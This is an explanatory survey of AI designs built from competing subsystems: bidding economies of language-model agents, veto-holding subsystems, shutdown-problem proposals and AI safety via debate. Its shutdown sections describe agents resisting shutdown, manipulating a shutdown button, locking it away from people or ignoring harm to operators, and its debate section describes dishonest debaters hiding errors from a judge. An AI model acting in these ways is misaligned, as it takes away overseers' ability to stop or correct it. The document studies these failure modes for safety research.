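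In their system, every subsystem has one fixed action and learns how much to bid for the chance to take it in each situation. The winner's gain at step *t* is:

gain = *r*ₜ + γ × (highest bid at step *t* + 1) − (second-highest bid at step *t*)

Here *r*ₜ is the reward from outside and γ is the discount on later rewards. The first two terms are the winner's revenue, and the last is the price it pays.

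If the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second highest, the auction creates money. With top bids of 9 and 5, for example, the seller receives 4 units more than the buyer pays. The buyer could even bid 90 and still pay 5, which would make the previous subsystem's work look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble and prevent it by giving every subsystem a clone with the same action. When both bid the true value, the two highest bids are equal, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

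They proved that, with clones, it is a Nash equilibrium for every subsystem to bid the total reward the system can expect if it takes that subsystem's action now and acts optimally afterwards. In that equilibrium, the system takes the best available action at every step.

Other equilibria can exist, and some are bad. Suppose two subsystems bid in an auction without clones, and winning is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so it has no reason to raise its bid, and the worse subsystem keeps control. Clones add competition, which makes such outcomes less likely during learning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will reach the good equilibrium.

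One of their experiments used a row of positions with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Systems without clones failed to learn the best strategy, which is to keep moving right. Adding clones didn't always fix this, because the subsystems drew their bids partly at random, so a subsystem and its clone rarely bid exactly the same amount. When sellers received the highest bid but buyers paid the second-highest, the subsystem for moving left ended up outbidding the one for moving right. In the best version, buyers paid the second-highest bid and sellers received that same amount.

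In another experiment, Chang and colleagues tested how well the system adapts by moving the reward from a green goal to a blue one. The subsystems were ready-made skills for opening a door and reaching either goal. The economy adapted much faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills, and fewer of its weights changed. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

Chang and Kaushik's plain-language account, *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (2020), compares ordinary training to a command economy, where one objective directly adjusts every part, and their own system to a market economy. According to the theorem, the market economy at its best does what an ideal command economy would do. The auction is designed to make the subsystems' separate interests serve a single goal.

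### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds an economy of this kind out of language models. Each subsystem has two prompts, a fixed bid and its own wealth. One prompt is a wake-up condition, which determines whether the subsystem is eligible to act in the current situation, and the other tells it what to do if it wins. All the subsystems run on the same model, whose weights never change, so they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth.

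At each step of a task:

1. The model applies every subsystem's wake-up prompt to the current state of the work and answers yes or no.
2. Among the subsystems with a yes, the one with the highest bid acts. Ties break at random.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner in a task pays "the house", which is outside the population.
4. The winner collects any reward.

In symbols, if *a* is the current winner, *p* the previous one, *b* a bid, *W* wealth and *r* the reward:

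*W*ₐ ← *W*ₐ − *b*ₐ + *r*

*W*ₚ ← *W*ₚ + *b*ₐ

The population of subsystems changes between tasks. Every subsystem periodically pays rent, and the system deletes those that run out of money. It replaces them by either mutating the prompts of the richest subsystem, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or rewriting the prompts of a bankrupt or poor one to correct its mistakes, which they call exploration.

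Charging subsystems rent removes those that are harmless but useless. The idea goes back to the agoric systems of the 1980s. *Incentive Engineering* proposed charging programs rent for storage, so that a group of programs that referred only to one another would have no outside income, run out of money and free up the space.

The first time a new subsystem is eligible to act, its bid is set to the highest competing bid plus a small random amount, and it never changes after that. The newcomer therefore wins its first auction, which gives it a chance to be tested. Without some rule like this, a subsystem that is always outbid would never be tested. *Incentive Engineering* describes the same problem in selling processor time to programs that can't raise their bids until they run. Its solution was to let a waiting program's bid rise over time until the program gets a turn, provided it can pay.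 Rising bids would also give a persistently outbid subsystem an occasional turn, which fixed bids don't.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor bids 6 and a verifier bids 8. They act in that order, and the system gets a reward of 10 if the final answer is right.

| | Pays | Receives if right | Net if right | Receives if wrong | Net if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 6 | +3 | 6 | +3 |
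| Executor | 6 | 8 | +2 | 8 | +2 |
| Verifier | 8 | 10 | +2 | 0 | −8 |

If the task fails, only the verifier loses money, because it is the last subsystem in the chain. The planner and the executor have already sold their work, so their profit depends directly on the next bid and is the same whether or not the answer is right.

Wrong answers affect the other subsystems only indirectly, and the effect can take a while to reach them. The verifier breaks even if the answers are right 80% of the time. At 70%, it loses an average of 1 per task, so savings of 20 would last about 20 tasks. When it goes broke, its replacement may bid much less. If no other subsystem is eligible at that step, the replacement bids just the small random amount, say 0.5. The executor still pays 6 but now receives only 0.5, so it starts to lose money too, and later the planner does as well.

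The training procedure takes back some of the undeserved profit. If a subsystem goes broke during a task, the procedure removes it, resets the others' wealth to its level before the task, and runs the task again. But if a task fails and no subsystem goes broke, the planner and the executor keep their money.

### Why the bids stay fixed

The Hayek machine's subsystems could change their bids from one situation to the next, as Chang's could. Qi and colleagues found that fixed bids worked better than several more flexible schemes, including letting the model choose the bids and setting each bid in proportion to the subsystem's wealth, as in Holland's system. They note that this fits Baum's finding that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles. A subsystem's income depends on the next bid, so if subsystems bid more whenever they expect the next bid to rise, bids can climb without any increase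 in the final reward.

Fixed bids are a drawback in a system that is supposed to register disagreement. Under W-learning, the fire subsystem could have a large weight in one situation and a small one in another, depending on what it had to lose. In Economy of Minds, a subsystem can stay out of an auction or enter it at its usual price, but it can't bid more when a decision matters more. A subsystem that grows rich still bids the same amount, so its wealth helps it survive and produce offspring but gives it no more influence over any one decision.

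Although no individual bid changes, selection can still move the bids of the population towards the value of acting. Qi and colleagues prove this for a situation *x* that keeps recurring. Let *V*(*a*, *x*) be the average amount that subsystem *a* receives after winning in *x*, counting both the reward and the next winner's payment. Let *V*\*(*x*) be the highest such value among the subsystems that could act there, β(*x*) the highest bid among those that keep winning there and never go broke, and ε the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid its competitors. Then, with probability 1:

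*V*\*(*x*) − ε ≤ β(*x*) ≤ *V*\*(*x*)

The upper limit holds because a subsystem that bids more than it receives on average eventually goes broke. The lower limit holds because a good newcomer can outbid the surviving subsystems and still make a profit if their bids are too low. A newcomer might go broke through early bad luck, which is less likely if it starts with more money, but there will be infinitely many such newcomers, and one of them will survive.

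The proof assumes that the amounts a subsystem receives are bounded, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that whenever bids are too low, there is some chance that a nearly optimal newcomer will appear. The distribution is hard to keep stable while the economy is learning, because most of a subsystem's income comes from other subsystems' bids and the population of bidders keeps changing. The last assumption takes for granted that rewriting prompts will eventually produce a very good subsystem, which is much of what the method is supposed to achieve. The theorem also describes the long run, whereas the experiments for which Qi and colleagues report the number of training tasks used only 30 to 100.

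If the theorem holds, competition leaves the subsystems with very little profit. In the example above, if the answers were always right, newcomers would push the verifier's bid up towards 10. The executor's work would then sell for nearly 10, so its bid would rise too, followed by the planner's, and almost the whole reward would go to the house. Similarly, in one of Kwee and colleagues' experiments, where the reward was 100, every surviving subsystem ended up bidding 100, so each paid out as much as it took in. Their savings still ranged from about 100 to 950, so wealth was a poor guide to what each one currently contributed.

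### What the economy scored

Qi and colleagues tested Economy of Minds on five kinds of task. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they started with planners, executors and verifiers that could each write only a short passage. They chose weak models and trained the economy on 100 problems, going from easy to hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single copy of the model that could work through the whole problem. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, compared with 44.3% for the single copy.

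The Llama economy averaged 43.9% over its runs, 8 points below the single agent. This average is a better guide than the best run to what a new run would achieve, because the highest of several scores partly reflects luck. The single agent's score is a published figure that the researchers did not rerun, and that agent had no practice on the 100 training problems. The experiment shows that an economy can greatly improve a group of restricted subsystems, but not that it reliably beats a single unrestricted one on MATH.

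The finance task was to answer questions about company filings using four tools, and each subsystem could use only one of them. The economy's mean score was 52.5%, and its best run scored 65.0%. A single agent with all four tools scored 45.0%, while debate between restricted agents and a method in which unrestricted agents learn from one another's experience both scored 50.0%. The test had only 20 questions, each worth 5 points, so the economy's average lead over the two stronger alternatives was half a question.

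Qi and colleagues also changed or removed parts of the economy:

| Task | Version | Mean (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| MATH | Rent ten times higher | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| MATH | Rewards four times larger | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| MATH | Rewards cut to a fifth | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Finance | Original | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Finance | No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Finance | No copying of rich subsystems | 33.5 | 60.0 |
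| Finance | No rewriting of failed subsystems | 26.0 | 40.0 |

The original did best in every comparison. Removing the auction lowered the mean finance score by less than one question, while removing the rewriting of failed subsystems lowered it by more than five. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing and rewriting prompts between tasks. The bidding that decides which subsystem acts during a task seems to contribute less, and its effect is less certain. Wealth still matters between tasks because it determines which prompts survive.

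The other three results also favoured the economy. On open-ended science questions, it averaged 8.5%, compared with 1.8% for the agents that share experience, and its best result was 20.0%, equivalent to four of 20 questions. In designing how a chip should run a neural network, it averaged 39.3 on a measure of energy and delay where lower is better, while a single agent with the same model scored 43.1 and a specialised non-language method 80.2. In a task on moving data cheaply between cloud providers, its average cost over three attempts was 673, compared with 930 for a single program-writing agent and 999 for repeated sampling from several agents without an economy. The comparison with repeated sampling is the best evidence that simply having many agents doesn't explain the results.

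None of this settles whether an economy is a good use of computing power. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the economies had 10 to 17 subsystems, and that the team still plans to compare them with single models on equal computing budgets. An economy could use much more computing power than a single model because the model has to check every subsystem's wake-up condition at every step. In one science task with 14 subsystems and only three actions, that would mean about 42 checks.

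### One source of income

All five tasks measured performance on a goal that the researchers had set, and none tested disagreement about values. The subsystems had different jobs and tools, but their income ultimately came from the same score. They also shared one model, so they probably had similar default opinions and blind spots. They could gain or lose income only during training. For the final tests, the researchers switched off payments, rent and replacement, which turned the bids into fixed priorities.

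In the science experiment, the economy gradually stopped using its critics, the verifiers. Early in training, one successful solution took ten steps, with verifiers checking the executor's work three times. Over several generations, the executor's prompt gained its own checks, such as counting whether there were enough equations to find the unknowns. By the time of the 14-subsystem task, the economy still had verifiers, but their wake-up conditions were no longer met, and a planner, an executor and an answer-writer got full marks without them. This is efficient if the executor's checks are as good as the verifiers'. But the same subsystem now does the work and checks it, and the economy will bring back an independent check only if that leads to more reward.

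A subsystem that objects on the basis of values is even less likely to earn back its bid. Suppose the panel planning a road through a wetland were an economy of this kind, and its reward depended on finishing the road cheaply. An environmentalist subsystem could win an auction and move the route, but the next subsystem would pay it less for the more expensive plan. After enough losses, the environmentalist would go broke, and the system would replace it with a version prompted to avoid the same "mistake". A subsystem with its own budget therefore loses money by dissenting, unless someone outside the system pays for what it protects.

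In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) suggest arranging that by replacing the single reward with a group of "consumers" who bid on the outcomes they want. They think this could help AI systems learn from people with diverse preferences. The environmentalist could then earn currency from consumers who value wetlands. How much it could do would depend on how much currency those consumers had, which someone would have to decide before the first auction.

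## Subsystems with a veto

A veto is the power to block an action and leave a default in place. Its holder can use it at every decision, however often it has used it before, whereas in an economy of subsystems, one that keeps objecting eventually runs out of money. A veto doesn't give its holder a reason to prefer one outcome to another, so that reason has to come from something else, such as a reward or a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the subsystem tries to maximize).

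### What a veto can and can't do

Call the default *D*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*) be the value of action *a* to veto holder *i*. If every holder blocks whatever is worse for it than the default, the system can take an action only if

*U*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*D*) for every *i*

If no action passes, the default happens. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026), a paper on voting rules, describes the simplest case, where there is only one alternative to the status quo and the status quo stays if anyone strictly prefers it.

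A vote is weaker than a veto because its effect depends on the other votes. A single judge on Shu's panel could rarely change a verdict, but a judge with a veto over approving code could have blocked code that the other six judges approved. A veto can only block, though, so the judge couldn't have used it to get code approved. Under W-learning, the fire subsystem on Humphrys's robot could take control and drive the robot to the fire. With just a veto, it could only have stopped the robot from going somewhere else.

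A large weight doesn't give a subsystem a true veto, because the others can outweigh it if they gain enough. Suppose an arbiter adds up the weighted scores of seven subsystems and approves a road if the total is positive. Six of them have a weight of 1 and gain 1 each from the road, while the seventh, an environmentalist with a weight of 7, loses 1. The total is −1, so the arbiter rejects the road. If the six gained 2 each, the total would be 5 and the arbiter would approve it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) avoids this problem for shutdown instructions by giving them lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers its task only to break ties, so no finite gain on the task can make up for disobeying.

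Unlike a hard-coded rule, a subsystem with a veto can accept something it dislikes in exchange for something else. A rule against building on wetlands blocks every road through one, even if the builders would restore a larger wetland nearby. An environmentalist subsystem with a veto could accept that deal, but it could also accept a bad one, which is a reason to prefer a rule where no deal should be possible. A component that can block actions but has no interest in the outcome works much like a rule.

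### A committee that must agree

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth worked out how a group behaves when each member has a veto. For example, suppose two people are ordering a pizza and will change the order only if both agree. One cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will switch from plain cheese to either topping, and from one topping to both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse.

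Economists call preferences like the committee's incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent person with a pepperoni pizza would swap it for a mushroom pizza that came with a free drink. The committee would refuse if its first member still prefers the pepperoni. No utility function can describe the committee's preferences, because it would have to give pepperoni the same number as both mushroom and mushroom with a drink, even though the committee prefers mushroom with a drink to mushroom alone.

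The committee's preferences still contain no cycles. It never accepts a swap that leaves a member worse off, so nobody can lead it through a series of swaps back to where it started and charge a little for each one. Wentworth argued that the reverse also holds: any agent whose preferences contain no cycles and cover a finite number of options has the same preferences as some committee with a unanimity rule. The smallest such committee has as many members as the preferences' "order dimension", which is two for the pizzas. As one commenter pointed out, this shows only that the agent behaves as if it contained separate parts, not that it does.

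The committee's final choice can depend on the order of the offers. If it starts with cheese and nobody offers a pizza with both toppings, it will keep whichever single topping is offered first. Wentworth saw the same pattern in financial markets. Traders turn down deals that leave them worse off, and how they divide the wealth depends on their earlier deals.

Wentworth left uncertain outcomes for later work, but economists already had a unanimity rule for them. In the expected multi-utility model, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004, an agent has several utility functions. It prefers one gamble to another only if every function agrees, and otherwise reserves judgment. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) builds on this model. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a related rule from the economist Truman Bewley, in which the agent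 has several sets of beliefs about the odds and all of them must favour the same option.

### Trading vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a committee is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) persuaded him that veto holders can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with themselves as the committee:

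| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Value to John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto.

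Suppose half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With their vetoes, David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. The contract raises these averages to 2.5 and 2.

The contract needs adjusting if one kind of offer is more common. If they start with anchovy 75% of the time, David's average under the contract falls from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this with a lottery in which John always gives up his veto but David gives up his with probability one third. They still end up with anchovy 75% of the time, but the other 25% is pepperoni instead of mushroom, and each gains 0.25.

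Wentworth and Lorell argue that veto holders have a reason to keep making such contracts until the group acts like a single agent with one utility function. The argument assumes that they can make binding contracts and that they agree about how likely each offer is. If it is right, a designer can't count on a veto to guarantee any particular outcome. John's veto protected him from swapping mushroom for anchovy, and he traded it away because he did better on average without it. An environmentalist subsystem could trade away its veto over one wetland for the same reason.

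Other researchers have defended incomplete preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen describes a decision rule under which no series of offers can force an agent with such preferences into a loss. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley argues that an agent can also protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences.

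Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. He proposes training an agent to have preferences only between futures of the same length, where a future ends when the agent shuts down. Such an agent might prefer earning more money over ten days to earning less over ten days, but it would have no preference between a ten-day future and a twenty-day one. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. Thornley's agent chooses at random when it lacks a preference, unlike Wentworth's committee, which keeps what it has.

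Wentworth warned in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences might still interfere with its shutdown button. For instance, it could block the button when it had a lot to gain from running and press it at other times, leaving the overall chance of shutdown the same. This is the same kind of lottery as in the pizza contract, with shutdown in place of anchovy.

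Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's approach also has a drawback. He discusses an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button delayed the end of the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game while choosing between the lengths almost at random. But suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while one that always presses the button gets 100. Thorstad notes that this gap can grow without limit.

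### Two subsystems and a shutdown button

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell returned to veto holders. They wanted an agent that works normally, stops when someone presses a shutdown button, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it. Any agents it builds should have the same properties. MIRI had tried and failed to combine these properties in a similar toy problem.

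The agent in the proposal acts twice. It takes a first action, which might include building other agents. Then somebody either presses the button or doesn't, and the agent observes which and takes a second action. It contains two subsystems:

- The work subsystem has a utility function for the agent's ordinary task and plans as if the button will stay unpressed.
- The shutdown subsystem has a utility function for shutting down and plans as if someone is certain to press the button.

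Both must approve each action, or the agent takes the default. The two can also negotiate and make binding contracts.

Unusually, each subsystem's assumption about the button holds whatever the agent does. Wentworth and Lorell write the assumptions as do(button = unpressed) and do(button = pressed). The "do" operation sets the button's state by hand in the subsystem's model of the world and cuts the links from everything that would normally affect it. The subsystem therefore plans as if no action can change the button's state.

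The first of three results that Wentworth and Lorell expect is a bet between the subsystems. The work subsystem can promise the shutdown subsystem full control if someone presses the button, because it treats that case as impossible and so expects to lose nothing. The shutdown subsystem can likewise promise the work subsystem full control if nobody presses the button, since it treats that case as impossible. Once the state of the button is known, one of them takes full control.

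The second is that the first action must be at least as good as the default for both subsystems. Suppose the agent is choosing whether to build a helper:

| First action | Value to the work subsystem | Value to the shutdown subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 5 |
| Build a helper that ignores the button | 10 | 0 |
| Build a helper that obeys the button | 9 | 6 |

The shutdown subsystem blocks the helper that ignores the button, and both subsystems approve the one that obeys it. The veto's main purpose in the proposal is to prevent the work subsystem from using the first step to make the button useless.

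The third is that the agent won't try to manipulate the button, because neither subsystem's plans include a way to do so. Wentworth and Lorell were least confident about this claim.

The bet also at least partly answers their own argument about contracts. Both subsystems see the bet as pure gain, so they make it before any other deal. Later contracts then have to benefit both of them with the bet already in place. A commenter noted that subsystems with limited time to think might find a worse deal first.

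### What the commenters found

One objection shows why the "do" matters. A commenter imagined three equally likely cases. In the first, someone presses the button, and in the second, nobody does, and both subsystems get 0 either way. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, and the work subsystem gets 6 while the shutdown subsystem gets −6. If the agent then leaves the button unpressed, the work subsystem's average over the unpressed cases is 3, and the shutdown subsystem's average over the pressed cases is 0. If the agent presses it, those averages are 0 and −3. Both subsystems therefore seem to gain from leaving it unpressed, and so from manipulating the button.

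The reply was that these averages use ordinary conditional probability, which lets a subsystem improve its numbers by changing which cases count as pressed. With the "do", each subsystem sets the button's state separately in all three cases, so control over the button appears to be worth nothing. The commenter accepted this but raised a different problem. What each subsystem stands to gain depends entirely on the button's state, so both need to read it accurately. They plan as if people can cut the button's wires or block the camera's view of it, but can never affect whether it gets pressed. Both would therefore prefer to keep the button in a high-security vault full of sensors, with no people inside.

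The proposal doesn't prevent this. The shutdown subsystem would not even veto removing the button, because it plans as if the button will be pressed anyway. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the agent would not particularly avoid killing its operators as a side effect. So the design might make an agent indifferent to whether people press the button, but it doesn't ensure that they can press it.

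Acting on false assumptions can also lose the agent money. It would bet that the button is independent of the person pressing it, and an outsider who knew better could win those bets. One suggested fix was a third subsystem with accurate beliefs that trades against the other two, but nobody knew whether this would restore a reason to influence the button.

Another commenter asked whether the shutdown subsystem would block every long-term investment. Suppose the default yields 0 at every step, while investing costs 1 now and yields 10 at every later step. The shutdown subsystem expects the agent to stop at the second step, so it would count only the loss. The reply was that these are the work subsystem's values, and the shutdown subsystem might not mind the loss. That is true, but it depends on someone writing a suitable utility function for shutdown, which the proposal assumes.

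### What a veto is worth

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the designer to give most of the "bargaining power" to the work subsystem, so that the agent would spend most of its effort on its task. A commenter asked what unequal bargaining power could mean when both subsystems have a veto. Either one could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything otherwise, however much power the designer meant it to have.

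A standard model from the mathematician John Nash helps to answer this. Suppose two subsystems can divide 10 units of some benefit, and each gets a fixed amount if they fail to agree: *d*₁ for the first and *d*₂ for the second. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over those amounts:

(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂)

With 10 units to divide, each subsystem gets its default amount plus half of whatever is left. If both would get 0 without an agreement, they get 5 each. If the first would get 4 without an agreement and the second would get 0, the first gets 4 plus half of the remaining 6, or 7, and the second gets 3. The veto rules are the same in both cases, but the first subsystem's veto gives it a stronger position in the second case because using it would leave the subsystem with 4 units instead of 0.

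Veto holders therefore have a reason to make the default better for themselves or worse for others before they negotiate. If the first subsystem would get 0 without an agreement but could make the second lose 4, the division would again be 7 and 3. Even if the first would lose 2 by carrying out the threat, it would still get 6 from an agreement. But the threat has to be credible, which gives each subsystem a reason to commit to a demand before the other does. If both commit to demanding 6 of the 10 units, they end up with the default.

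One way to give one veto holder more power is to build an unequal split into the arbiter, for instance by awarding the work subsystem 90% of the gain over the default. If both defaults were 0, the work subsystem would get 9 and the shutdown subsystem 1. If the shutdown subsystem's default were 4 instead, it would get 4.6, which is its default plus 10% of the remaining 6. This approach works only if the subsystems can't negotiate or make threats outside the arbiter's rule.

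Commenters also suggested vetoes that work only some of the time. Suppose both defaults are 0 and the shutdown subsystem's veto has a 20% chance of working. If it fails, the work subsystem takes all 10 units. Without an agreement, the work subsystem can then expect 8 and the shutdown subsystem 0, so Nash's solution is again 9 to 1. This allocates bargaining power, but a shutdown subsystem that fails to block a dangerous successor four times out of five is a weak safeguard. The other suggestions were to give the subsystems different amounts of computing power, or different expectations about how the others would respond to threats.

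Nash bargaining avoids one of the problems with separate rewards, because a subsystem gains nothing by inflating its rewards. Multiplying all of its values by ten multiplies the product of gains by ten for every possible agreement, so the best agreement stays the same. However, gains are measured from the default, so the default can now affect the choice between two other actions. A moral parliament, in which delegates for rival ethical theories bargain over what to do, would also need a default from which to measure gains.

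### Deadlock

Vetoes favour the status quo, and adding more can make a system unable to act. If 500 subsystems each had an independent 1% chance of blocking a plan, the plan would have less than a 1% chance of passing. One commenter raised this problem for extensions of Wentworth and Lorell's design, which would need a separate subsystem for each possible set of instructions from the operator. Another replied that subsystems for neighbouring cases, such as a button press a moment earlier or later, would be nearly alike and tend to agree.

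The political scientist George Tsebelis made a similar point about governments in *Veto Players* (2002). He defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In his theory, the distance between the players' preferences matters as well as their number. Suppose two of them are deciding how far a road should run from a wetland. One wants it 2 km away and the other 6 km, and each prefers distances closer to its ideal. If the current plan is 4 km, any change makes one of them worse off, so the plan stays. If the plan is 9 km, both would accept anything between 3 and 9 km.

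A third player who prefers 4 km would make no difference in either case, because 4 km lies between the other two players' preferred distances. One who prefers 8 km would shrink the acceptable range from 3–9 km to 7–9 km. The outcome also depends on who makes the proposals. With two players and a current plan of 9 km, the player who prefers 2 km could propose a distance just over 3 km, while the player who prefers 6 km could propose exactly 6 km. A subsystem that both writes the plans and has a veto is therefore much stronger than one that can only veto plans.

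The best-known historical case of deadlock is the *liberum veto* in the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything it had already passed. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws. Neighbouring powers that benefited from a weak Commonwealth paid deputies to object, and needed to win over only one. Deputies sometimes got round the veto by forming a confederation, which could decide by majority. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto.

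The liberum veto was especially destructive because one objection cancelled a whole session's work. A designer can limit each AI veto to a single action, or to the matters a subsystem is responsible for. Bribery is harder to rule out, because anyone who benefits when an action is blocked has a reason to target the veto holder that is easiest to influence.

Deadlock also occurs among language models. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had six models judge six designs for keeping a network of computers in agreement when some of them are faulty. Three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three of GPT-4, and each had its own concern, such as proofs, cost or simplicity. All six designs met the basic technical requirements. The researchers applied four decision rules, once each:

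| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Any model can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| Mixed rule written by the models | 2 |
| Mixed rule after one revision | 3 |

Under the first rule, models focused on proofs objected to the efficient designs, and models focused on efficiency objected to the designs with clear proofs. Averaging the scores ended the deadlock because high scores could make up for low ones. A design with five scores of 0.72 and one of 0 would pass.

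The mixed rule rejected a design if it scored too far below any model's favourite, or if another design was at least as good for every model and better for one. The remaining designs then needed enough support over several rounds of discussion. A model could still block a design, but only by identifying a specific technical fault that it judged unresolved. The experiment didn't measure whether the accepted designs were better than the rejected ones, so accepting more designs was not necessarily an improvement.

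The models also had nothing to gain from agreeing, since one that vetoed all six designs was no worse off than one that accepted a compromise. Subsystems that all did badly under the default might well have found more to agree on. The first rule gave the models no way to amend a design or trade one objection for another. The veto didn't apply to changes in the rule itself, which needed the support of only four of the six models. The revision they adopted had five.

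A reviewer with limited power can still use it badly. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) studied language models that could replace another agent's decision, which is a broader power than a veto. Reviewers could correct wrong decisions but also spoil right ones. With an explicit menu of actions, one of the two models no longer spoiled any right decisions, but it also declined to make useful corrections. No single rule about when reviewers could step in was best for both models and both kinds of task.

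### When doing nothing is safe

Wentworth and Lorell suggest doing nothing as their agent's default, but this may almost exactly satisfy the shutdown subsystem's goal, in which case that subsystem will block all work. They list this as the most important new problem their design creates. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* suggested adding an option in which the agent does nothing and the shutdown subsystem also gets a small bonus. The work subsystem could then bargain for some time to work by agreeing to take the bonus option the rest of the time. Another commenter thought choosing a good default was probably as hard as the original problem.

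The default can also determine which side a veto helps. If no road gets built without an agreement, the environmentalist already has what it wants and can demand large concessions in return for its consent. If construction on the cheapest route starts at the end of the month unless the panel agrees on another plan, the environmentalist can't use its veto to save the wetland. It can only block alternatives, some of which might be better for the wetland than the default.

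Inaction is a fairly safe default when waiting changes little and leaves the other options open, as when an agent asks to delete files or send money. It is a poor default when something harmful is already happening. If any subsystem on Humphrys's robot could make it stand still, a fire would keep burning while the subsystems disagreed. Similarly, a self-driving car on a motorway shouldn't stop steering when its subsystems disagree.

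For such cases, a designer can choose a more active default, such as slowing down and pulling over. No single default suits every situation, so some part of the system has to recognise which one applies. That part gains power over every subsystem with a veto, because if it determines whether the car is in an emergency, it also determines what the car does when another subsystem vetoes an action.

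## Subsystems rewarded for checking one another

A veto is useful only if its holder notices that something is wrong. Checking takes effort, and a subsystem that isn't rewarded for finding faults may not check carefully. Some designs therefore reward one subsystem for exposing another's mistakes. The best known is debate, in which two copies of a model compete to convince a judge.

### How debate works

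Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a model by having two copies of it argue in front of a human judge. Both copies see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so each has a stake in exposing the other's errors. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards the model can answer questions directly.

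The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice suggests Alaska while Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last disputed point, rather than compare everything about the two places. If Bob's reply were false, Alice could say so and win.

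Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. If Alice claims there are 170, she has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without counting the primes.

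In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can supervise. A judge who can only check finished solutions can handle problems in the complexity class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which contains NP and also covers perfect play in games such as Go with a limit on the number of turns. In the first experiment, which was much more modest, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels.

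### Mistakes that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can still win by hiding a mistake well enough. In a debate that repeatedly splits a question into smaller ones, the dishonest debater can split an easy question into very hard parts. The honest debater may then know there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had come up in experiments by 2020.

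*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If Alice submits a tangled piece of code, Bob can give low probabilities to the parts where bugs are likely, and she loses unless she can show that a particular estimate is wrong.

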